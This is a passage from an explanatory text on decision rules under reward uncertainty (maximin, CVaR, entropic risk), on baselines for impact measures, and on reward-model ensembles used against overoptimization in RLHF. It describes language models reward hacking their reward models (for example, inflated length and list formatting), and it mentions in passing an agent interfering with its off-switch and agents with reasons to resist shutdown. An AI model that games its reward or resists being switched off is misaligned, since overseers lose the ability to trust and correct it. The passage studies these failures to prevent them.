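The variance penalty is simple to calculate but easy to misuse, because variance includes deviations above the expected score as well as below it. With k at 0.5, a plan that scores 30 under the likely goal and 1 under the unlikely one has a penalized score of −10.7. The agent would therefore choose to do nothing, even though that is worse under both goals.

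### A dial between the average and the worst case

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) built a planner that lets the user choose how to balance expected value against conditional value at risk (CVaR). They argue that a self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor should mostly carry on. A strict worst-case rule would make both machines stop.

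Their planner takes a distribution over reward functions, which can come from demonstrations, a stated proxy or a prior, and maximizes

λ E[ψ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ]

where ψ is the performance of a policy under a reward drawn from the distribution. CVaR_α is the average over the worst 1 − α of the probability. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary averaging, and setting it to 0 leaves only the tail. With the three plans and a 10 percent tail, the agent chooses C when λ is below 0.22, B when it is between 0.22 and 0.89, and A above that.

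For a finite sample of reward functions, the definition of CVaR needs some care, since the edge of the tail can fall in the middle of an outcome. Brown and colleagues use the form

CVaR_α[X] = max over s of { s − E[(s − X)₊] / (1 − α) }

where (s − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of s, or zero if it doesn't. This turns the whole planning problem into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. Optimizing value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

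One test of the planner used a factory that must decide when to replace worn machine parts. Replacement is expensive. Letting a machine age costs little on average, but the cost has a long tail that grows with the machine's age. The test used 2,000 reward functions drawn from the prior and measured risk over the worst 1 percent. The risk-neutral policy never replaced anything. The policy with λ at 0 always replaced parts in the oldest of four states, and sometimes did so in the two states before it. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the worst 1 percent.

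Another test used a grid of white and red cells and a single demonstration that stayed on white, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. When Brown and colleagues measured performance relative to the demonstrator, the planner avoided red completely at low values of λ and took a shortcut through it at higher values. This version and one that used absolute reward did better than two earlier methods, one risk-neutral and one based on maximin. However, the comparison used the same kind of posterior that the planner was optimizing, so it shows that the planner achieves the trade-off it aims for, but not whether the posterior was any good. Brown and colleagues warn that the method "does not guarantee safety".

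Both tests were tiny. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to tasks with continuous states and actions, where solving a linear program over every state would be impractical.

### One formula for several kinds of pessimism

The entropic rule in the last row of the table passes each score through an exponential, averages the results, and converts the average back with a logarithm. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that several other rules are special cases of it. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model against a reward model learned from people's judgements, but the algebra applies to any uncertain reward.

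They derive the rule by imagining an adversary who may change the agent's beliefs from P to some other distribution Q, at a price. The score of a plan is

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖P) }

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescales the result. Substituting this choice back into the formula gives −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. (This β sets the price of pessimism and has nothing to do with the β that measured a designer's skill.)

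With β at 10, the adversary raises the probability of the unlikely goal from 10 to 99 percent when judging plan A, but only to 23 percent when judging plan B, because the change lowers B's score less. If β is very large, the penalty for changing the probabilities keeps them almost fixed, and the score approaches the mean. If β is close to zero, the penalty is negligible, and the score approaches the lowest value with nonzero probability. The agent chooses A when β is above about 51, B when it is between 0.87 and 51, and C when it is below 0.87.

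CVaR has a similar interpretation. Its adversary can change the probabilities without penalty, but cannot multiply any of them by more than 1/(1 − α). With a 20 percent tail, the adversary can raise the unlikely goal's probability from 10 to 50 percent, which gives plan A its score of −15.

If the uncertain reward follows a normal distribution, the entropic rule is exactly the variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β). For other distributions, the penalty is only an approximation, and Hahami and colleagues show that it becomes too pessimistic when β is small. With β at 1, the entropic rule scores plan A at −47.7, while the penalty scores it at −207.5, far below plan A's reward under either candidate. The penalty can also be too lenient. With β at 10, it scores plan A at −9.1 instead of −27.1, because variance doesn't distinguish a small chance of disaster, which the agent needs to notice in a near-miss,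 from a small chance of a windfall.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default when there are only a few reward models, because the finer details of the distribution are then hard to estimate. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent. Their paper gives a derivation and an illustration but does not test the recommendation on a trained model.

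The same paper derives the opposite rule, β log E[exp(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the score. The rule comes from a standard Bayesian approach that treats high reward as evidence that an action is optimal, then averages over what the reward might be. With β at 10 and the same beliefs, plan A scores 18.9 under this rule and −27.1 under the pessimistic one.

### The case for averaging in decision theory

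The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument for averaging in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that he thought any rational person's preferences should satisfy, and proved that someone whose preferences satisfy them all acts as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. A few years earlier, he had proposed minimax regret as a rule for statisticians who had no agreed probabilities.

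Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) weakened one of the standard conditions for rational choice and added an aversion to uncertainty. A person who meets the resulting conditions acts as if she had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Their theory accounts for how many people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. They would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices. A person who considers every proportion possible and judges each bet by the worst one would make both choices.

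For the three plans, the theory gives a range of behaviour between averaging and maximin. If the agent allows for every probability between 5 and 30 percent for the unlikely goal, the lowest expected scores are −1 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so it chooses B. If it allows for every probability from 0 to 100 percent, it follows maximin.

Defenders of averaging reply that other rules leave an agent open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. *Robustness as a path to AI alignment* points out that this defence itself involves a worst case, since it requires that no adversary could exploit the agent. A reply to the paper rejects the comparison, holding that Bayesian reasoning excludes worst-case thinking entirely. Both are partly right, because the argument for consistent preferences considers an adversary, but the agent then chooses between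 plans without considering one.

The entropic rule avoids much of this dispute. It ranks plans in the same order as the average of −exp(−r/β), which is an ordinary concave utility. An agent that uses it can satisfy all of Savage's conditions if r is a score, like money, rather than a measure of how much an outcome matters. This suggests putting the caution into the goals and then averaging as usual.

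### Whether a good mixture is already conservative

Armstrong defends that approach. He argues that people fear hard optimization because of what they already know about their values: many goods have diminishing returns, some are necessary for anything else to matter, and letting some variables fall too low is disastrous. A designer can build this knowledge into every candidate goal, and a weighted average of the candidates will preserve it. If someone finds a reason to prefer the minimum over the average, that reason must be some danger, which the designer can add to the candidates with the appropriate weight. Armstrong concludes that a well-built average should do at least as well as any other rule, though he admits he hasn't fully proved it.

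The earlier example of four goods shows what he means. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that only the first three goods count and a 10 percent chance that all four do, with each good valued by the logarithm of its amount. Averaging the two goals gives the fourth good a tenth of its full weight, so the optimizer keeps about 0.13 units of it, as before. If each good were instead valued in proportion to its amount, the optimizer would keep none of the fourth.

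Maximin would keep a whole unit of the fourth good, which is better if that good matters. If it doesn't, maximin gives up 0.86 points to protect something worthless, while maximizing the average gives up only 0.10. Armstrong objects that the bare minimum ignores trade-offs like this even when the designer knows them. In his model, the designer knows how many variables are necessary but not which ones. If only one in a thousand is necessary, letting a random one fail lowers the average by 0.1 percent of the value at stake, but the minimum treats every variable as necessary. If one variable has already failed, the minimum is zero, and an optimizer maximizing it will sacrifice almost everything else for a tiny chance of repairing that variable.

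Maximin looks much better when an opponent is actually choosing the worst case. Suppose the opponent has hidden a landmine on one of two roads and can predict how a driver will reason. A driver who always takes the left road because it seems slightly safer will hit the mine, since the opponent will have predicted that choice. Tossing a coin limits the risk to one half, wherever the mine is. A Bayesian can reach the same answer by modelling the opponent, but working out what the opponent would do amounts to the same worst-case calculation.

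Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected to an earlier version of Armstrong's argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). His premise is that a somewhat wrong goal becomes unsafe under enough optimization. A weighted average of somewhat wrong goals is also somewhat wrong. The average may be closer to the true goal than its parts are, and so withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski sees no reason why averaging should prevent failure altogether.

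An optimizer that maximizes a weighted average of possible goals may not satisfy each goal even partly. Suppose every goal is scored from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight p. Ruining the true goal lowers the average by at most p, while satisfying all the others can raise it by as much as 1 − p. If p is less than a half, ruining the true goal can therefore be the best available choice.

Demski gives the example of an AI that thinks its goal is equally likely to be making paperclips or making staples. It might look for an object that works as both. But if each such object needs more than twice as much metal as a plain paperclip, the AI gets a higher expected score by betting all its metal on either paperclips or staples. Splitting the metal evenly between them has the same expected score as that bet, so the AI has no reason to prefer splitting it.

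Armstrong answers that the argument about weights below a half holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If the goal's value falls steeply when some key variable runs out, ruining that goal lowers the average by far more than p, and the optimizer will stop well before doing so. The paperclip case supports this. If each goal values its product by the square root of the amount, an even split has an expected score of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for putting everything into one product.

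This answer is right about logarithms and square roots, but a good being necessary is not enough to make the optimizer keep it. Suppose the fourth good is worth nothing in itself, but there is a 10 percent chance that everything else becomes worthless if less than half a unit of it remains. Keeping half a unit leaves 3.5 units of the other goods. Giving it up leaves 4 units with a 90 percent chance of keeping their value, for an expected value of 3.6, so the Bayesian optimizer gives it up. Armstrong accepts such gambles when the probabilities are right, and a designer who trusts the 10 percent figure should perhaps accept this one too, though a designer who made the figure up has less reason to.

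Demski concedes that his worst case is also too pessimistic because candidate goals with substantial probability usually come from the same evidence. They should therefore largely agree, and it may be hard to do very badly on one while doing well on the rest. But they agree most about familiar situations. A powerful optimizer will search unfamiliar ones for plans that most candidates score unusually highly, and those high scores will outweigh the low scores from the few others.

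How much the average protects therefore depends on the quality of the agent's beliefs. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives an example in which good beliefs are enough. As with Arbital's ten actions, the highest proxy scores are usually the noisiest, so the expected true value rises with the score at first and then falls back towards the average. An agent that knows how the errors vary picks a moderately high score without any extra rule of caution. But if the agent is wrong about how the errors vary, its calculated average is only another proxy, and maximizing it brings back the original problem. Demski similarly points out that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the truth is among the candidates.

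Information about the direction of the errors can help too. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong adds to his model the fact that maximizing the proxy is worse for the true objective than some default policy. The possible errors then no longer cancel, so the agent stops blindly maximizing the proxy. According to one reply, however, the agent may find a different policy with an equally inflated score, since the added fact doesn't rule that out.

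Demski also mentions a rule that never sacrifices a goal completely. It raises each goal's score to the power of that goal's weight and multiplies the results, so the product is zero if any score is zero. He suspects that the rule has problems of its own, and applying it to the three plans reveals one. Scores cannot be negative, so somebody must decide how bad an outcome has to be to count as zero. The rule chooses plan B if −60 counts as zero, but plan A if −100 does.

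## The baseline against which the worst case is measured

Maximin needs a zero point for every candidate goal, as does Demski's rule of multiplying goals together. This is easy to overlook because maximin gives an answer wherever the zeros are set.

Suppose action 1 scores 5 more than action 2 under one candidate goal and 1 less under another. If action 2 scores zero under both, action 1 scores 5 and −1, so maximin picks action 2 because its lowest score is higher. If action 1 scores zero under both, action 2 scores −5 and 1, so maximin picks action 1. The ranking of the actions under each candidate is the same in both cases.

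Averaging doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one candidate's scores raises the average of every action equally. If the first candidate has probability p, the average score of action 1 is higher by 5p − (1 − p) wherever the zeros are, so an averaging agent picks it whenever p is above one sixth. But adding a constant can change which candidate gives an action its lowest score. CVaR, the variance penalty and the entropic rule are also sensitive to constants that differ between candidates. Minimax regret isn't, because it compares actions only within each candidate. Here it picks action 1, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 5 for the other action.

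In inverse reward design, these constants depend on the feature encoding. In the earlier lava example, maximin chose the detour, which scored −6 under both candidates, over the short route, which scored −4 under one and −14 under the other. Suppose the lava feature is instead 1 for a route that avoids lava and 0 for a route that crosses it. The cautious candidate now gives a bonus of 10 for avoiding lava rather than a penalty of 10 for crossing it. The short route scores −4 under both candidates, and the detour scores −6 under one and 4 under the other. The worst case is now −4 for the short route and −6 for the detour, so maximin chooses the short route through the lava.

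If an option scores zero under every candidate goal, it becomes the default for an agent using maximin, which will leave it only for an option that scores above zero under all of them. The choice of zero point therefore determines the agent's fallback.

### Three baselines in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines in the appendix to their paper. One gives the robot's initial state a score of zero under every sampled reward. With this baseline, the robot tends to stay where it is when the samples disagree so much that no route scores well under all of them.

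Another baseline is the average behaviour that the proxy produced in training. The robot subtracts the score of that behaviour under each candidate, so by default it tries to match the feature totals it would have collected in training. Alice's training route and the detour round the lava are both six steps of dirt, so the detour scores zero under both candidates, however the lava feature is encoded. The short route scores 2 if lava is harmless and −8 if it isn't, so the robot takes the detour.

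The remaining baseline compares a trajectory with the others available on the same map. For each candidate w, the robot subtracts

c(w) = log Σ exp(w·f(ξ))

where the sum runs over every possible trajectory ξ and f(ξ) is its feature totals. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is usually close to the largest exponent, so this is a softened version of minimax regret. With only the two routes available, the short one scores −0.1 and −8.0 and the detour −2.1 and 0.0. Their regrets are 0 and 8 for the short route, and 2 and 0 for the detour.

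Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in a preliminary comparison of planning methods that the choice of baseline made a substantial difference, and that the training average did best. They think the training average did well because the test maps resembled the training maps. Even with lava present, the robot could usually find a route like one it had taken before. They expect the right choice to be "situational", which seems correct. Matching the feature totals from training is not much use in an environment that offers nothing similar, and if the designer tested carelessly, this baseline makes her mistake the default.

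### A free constant for every prompt

Reward models for language models have the same problem, because developers usually train them on comparisons. A person sees two responses to a prompt x and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ as

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant C(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine C(x). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that two reward models may therefore have different constants, which makes the minimum or median of their scores meaningless. The earlier example describes exactly this problem if actions 1 and 2 are two responses and the two candidates are reward models.

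Their remedy adds a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores. This pulls the average of each training pair's scores towards zero. If the two actions were a training pair, action 1 would score 2.5 and −0.5 and action 2 would score −2.5 and 0.5, so maximin would pick action 1. Reward models trained on judgements of single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't need this correction.

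In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) instead measure scores relative to those of a reference policy, usually a model trained to reproduce the responses in the dataset. Their method repeatedly samples several responses, selects the one the current reward model scores highest, and adjusts the reward model to lower that response's score relative to those of the reference policy's responses. A second term in the objective keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons.

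The subtraction is essential because without it, training could lower every score by the same large constant. That would satisfy the demand for pessimism and fit the comparisons as well as before, but it wouldn't change which response wins. On a summarization task, selecting responses with the pessimistic model instead of an ordinary reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the choice of reference policy contributed.

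### Comparing the sizes of different goals

Fixing the zero point still leaves the scale undetermined. If the second candidate's scores are multiplied by 100, action 1 still wins by 5 under the first candidate but now loses by 100 under the second, so minimax regret switches to action 2. Averaging is also affected. It now picks action 1 only if the first candidate's probability is above 95 percent, rather than 17 percent.

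Under maximin, the effect of rescaling a candidate goal's scores also depends on the zero point. Suppose one plan scores −4 and −1 under two candidates, and another scores −2 and −3. Multiplying the second candidate's scores by 100 makes them the worst for both plans, so that candidate alone determines the choice. But if the scores are gains of 4 and 1 for one plan and 2 and 3 for the other, the same multiplication makes the second candidate's scores too high to be the minimum, and the first candidate alone determines the choice.

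Comparisons between responses give a reward model's scores a scale but not a zero point. A difference of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time, and a difference of 5 means they almost always do. But the scale measures how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. Readers might reliably prefer a summary with fewer typos, yet split evenly between an accurate summary and one that gets an important fact wrong.

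Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right. One theory may count a death as a loss of 1 and another as a loss of 1,000, with no way to convert between the two units. One proposed solution rescales the theories so that they all have the same range from worst option to best. Another rescales them to have the same variance across the options.

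The table gives the lowest score after rescaling for each of the three plans from the previous section. Before rescaling, plan A scores 20 and −50 under the two goals, B scores 8 and −2, and C scores 0 and 0. The last two rows add a fourth plan that scores −1,000 and −60, which is worse than every other plan under both goals.

| Scores used | A | B | C | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −50 | −2 | 0 | C |
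| Same range | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | B |
| Same variance, mean zero | −1.41 | −0.16 | −1.14 | B |
| Same range, fourth plan added | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.98 | C |
| Same variance, fourth plan added | −0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 | B |

Both methods make maximin less conservative on the original three plans. But with equal ranges, adding a plan that nobody would choose changes the decision from B to C. With equal variance, the decision stays the same, though only by a narrow margin.

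Both methods do worse in the lava example. When there are only two options and the candidates disagree about which is better, each option is best under one candidate and worst under the other, so equalizing either the range or the variance always produces a tie. The robot becomes indifferent between walking two extra steps and risking a loss of 8. Rescaling has removed the information that one mistake would be much worse than the other, which was the reason for caution.

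*Attainable utility preservation* uses a different normalization. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent its stated reward minus a penalty for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Subtracting the value of doing nothing gives every goal a zero point. The division makes λ easier to interpret. In the test worlds, reaching the target ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the fraction was exactly 1. The target was worth 1, so no agent with λ above 1 went there.

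The division corrects for a change of units applied to all the auxiliary goals, but not for a change applied to just one. Suppose two goals are each worth 10 after doing nothing, and an action reduces the first goal's value by 1 and the second's by 5. The fraction is 6/20, or 0.30. If the first goal's values are multiplied by 100, the fraction falls to 105/1,010, or about 0.10, and the loss of half the second goal's value contributes very little to it.

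### Doing nothing as the baseline

Attainable utility preservation is an *impact measure*, a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. Impact measures also need a baseline, although they don't use a worst-case rule, and researchers have studied how particular baselines fail.

Using the starting state as the baseline, an obvious choice, gives an agent penalized for any departure from that state a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests this baseline in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Two of the three penalties tested led the agent to take the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it. Those agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 was ideal, whereas an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

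The *inaction* baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the sushi but creates another problem, called *offsetting*. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Under most of the penalties, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

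Turner and colleagues introduced *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. With this baseline and randomly generated auxiliary goals, their planning agent achieved the best outcome in all five grid worlds they tested. The same planner failed in one world with the inaction baseline and in two with the starting-state baseline. However, the planner had a perfect model of its surroundings, and a version that learned without one interfered with its off-switch.

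Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so it will break even if the agent then does nothing. The usual solution is to simulate what would happen if the agent stopped acting after each choice. The simulation predicts the breakage, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go of the vase.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a drawback of this solution. (Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum where she posted it.) In her example, an agent accelerates a car along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on incurs no further penalty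 and stopping probably does. Braking would offset the effect of accelerating, which is what people want here, just as they want someone who opens a door to go shopping to close it behind them.

Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains complete, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other damage. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being switched off, and many tasks have no single point at which they are complete.

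### When the fallback is unsafe

Using any version of inaction as the baseline assumes that doing nothing is reasonably safe. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but for a car on a motorway it probably means a crash. Lindner and colleagues note that measuring from the start doesn't help if the system took over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

An unsafe baseline also makes lesser harms look acceptable. When an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent with the stepwise baseline therefore incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give this example as a limitation of their own method.

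Under a worst-case rule, the danger of a bad default depends on whether every candidate goal counts it as bad. Suppose a car will crash unless it brakes, and doing nothing scores zero. Braking scores 100 under a goal that includes the passengers' safety but −1 under one that includes only a smooth ride. The lowest score for braking is −1, so maximin selects doing nothing and the car crashes. If the smooth-ride goal also assigned a large penalty to crashing, braking would be better under both goals and the rule would select it. A bad default is therefore most dangerous when a candidate goal has the kind of omission that the method is supposed to guard against.

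The natural remedy is a better default, such as following the road, pulling over or handing control to a person. Krakovna and colleagues think such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts design a policy known to be safe, but warn that this is slow and sometimes infeasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, but still relies on a designated baseline action as the safe fallback. Choosing a safe default already requires some knowledge of the true objective, such as knowing that stopping on the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in the fast lane.

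## Pessimism over ensembles of reward models

When developers train a language model on human judgements, the proxy objective is usually a reward model, which gives each response a single score without indicating how reliable it is. Developers can instead train several reward models for the same task and treat this *ensemble* as a candidate set. The system can then apply the same rules of caution as before, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the scores vary. This helps more if the reward models make different mistakes.

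### How a language model learns from a reward model

Training usually starts from a language model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good responses. This model generates pairs of responses, people pick the one they prefer in each pair, and developers train the reward model on those choices. The reward model is normally also a language model, but its last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word.

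*Best-of-n sampling* generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small adjustments. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty for the KL divergence between the adjusted model's responses and the original model's.

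The same divergence roughly measures how much optimization has taken place. For best-of-n sampling, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Picking the best of 64 responses gives about 3.2 nats, and picking the best of 12,500 gives only about 8.4. Reinforcement learning often produces a much larger divergence.

### A gold model in place of people

Detecting overoptimization requires the true objective, and paying people to judge responses throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

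The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they erode. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β doubles both the best attainable score and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000.

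Larger proxies had a lower β. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. When the language model being optimized was larger, it started from a better score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The formula also suggests that retraining the reward model on fresh labels at k equal intervals would raise the final gold score by βd log k, if α and β stay the same each time. The researchers derived this gain but did not test it.

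Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because the expected gold score would then keep rising, only more slowly, as in Garrabrant's counterexample. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart failure. For instance, longer answers might always be better among the training examples, so the reward model learns that length is good, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any of those examples. They had seen optimized models do this in other experiments.

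This setup measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want, because it treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition. It therefore misses cases where a judge picks a response that only looks correct.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

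### Disagreement as a warning

A reward model's training data supports its scores only for responses similar to those in the data, and its other scores are extrapolations. Two reward models that fit the same data equally well may extrapolate differently because they started from different random parameters or were trained on the examples in a different order. If their scores for a response differ, the data was not enough to determine how good the response is. Inverse reward design also treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty when some of its candidate weights penalize lava and others don't.

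Suppose five reward models score two responses to a prompt. One response is a plain, good answer. The other is off-topic and bad, but it contains something that the first reward model greatly overrates.

| Response | True value | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.5 | 9.0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | −3.4 |

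A system that used only the first reward model would choose the off-topic answer. A system that used the mean would also choose it, because one large error outweighs four accurate scores. The two cautious rules choose the plain answer.

### Five reward models trained on the same data

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a version of the gold-model setup built from public models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. The main experiments used ensembles of five reward models with 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters of the final layer and the order of the data.

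Human judges often disagree, so the researchers also ran a version with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random. They compared single reward models with three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. These figures are only a rough guide, because a percentage gain in a reward score depends on where zero is on the scale. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

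Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the ensemble's two cautious rules only reduced it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also measured disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the language model optimized their mean, but rose only about 20 percent when it optimized the mean minus a variance penalty. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which a language model that optimizes only the mean drifts towards responses that one member overrates. Low variance does not show that the responses were good, because it would also result if the language model had found a mistake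 common to all five members.

Ensembles of four or five members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five. The benefit also remained with a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the language model.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a broader test the same year on three tasks. They used human judgements for two of them, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. For the third, summarizing documents accurately, they trained the reward models on data about whether one statement follows from another.

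Reward models built on the same pretrained model might share its weaknesses. "Helping or Herding?" tested this by pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. Fine-tuning each one five times for each task gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on familiar data. At the largest model size, their accuracy on the Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them scored the same 16 new summaries, they ranked the same one highest only 57 percent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40 percent if they didn't.

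Best-of-64 sampling exposed some of the errors that the reward models shared. The reward model that chose the summaries gave them an average score of 2.88. Others built on the same pretrained model gave them 2.63, and those built on different pretrained models gave them 2.35. Reward models built on the same pretrained model therefore shared part of the overestimate. The scores diverged further during reinforcement learning.

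Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately accordingly did better than those with shared pretraining. In the Reddit task, a reward model or ensemble chose the best of 64 sampled summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with a summary from the starting model. The larger model rated the chosen summary better 85.3 percent of the time for a single reward model, 87.3 percent for the mean of five with shared pretraining, and 90.0 percent for the mean of five with separate pretraining.

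The lowest-score rule did worse overall than the alternatives. With separately pretrained members at the largest size, it reached 88.3 percent on the Reddit task and 79.2 percent on the assistant task, compared with 90.0 and 81.6 percent for the mean. It did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task, where Eisenstein and colleagues think variance may have been a bigger problem. The differences between rules were small, and the choice of members usually mattered more than how they were combined.

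Reinforcement learning optimized harder against the ensembles. The next table gives the average score that the larger reward model assigned after training on the assistant task with reward models of 220 million parameters. The KL penalty weakens from left to right, so the language model moves further from where it started.

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
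| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, shared pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

A more varied ensemble allows more optimization before the score falls, but does not prevent the fall. In this case the score fell further under the rule that penalizes disagreement than under the plain mean, the opposite of what one would expect if disagreement identified the errors that mattered. With larger reward models, the separately pretrained ensembles showed no such decline.

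The evaluator may have made all of these results look better than they were, since it was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on that data, as a judge. It gave similar rankings but detected more reward hacking, with win rates falling as reinforcement learning moved the model being trained further from its starting point.

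### Mistakes that every member makes

The researchers then examined the optimized models' responses. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the model's responses were lists. Three of the five reward models in the ensemble had the same effect when used individually.

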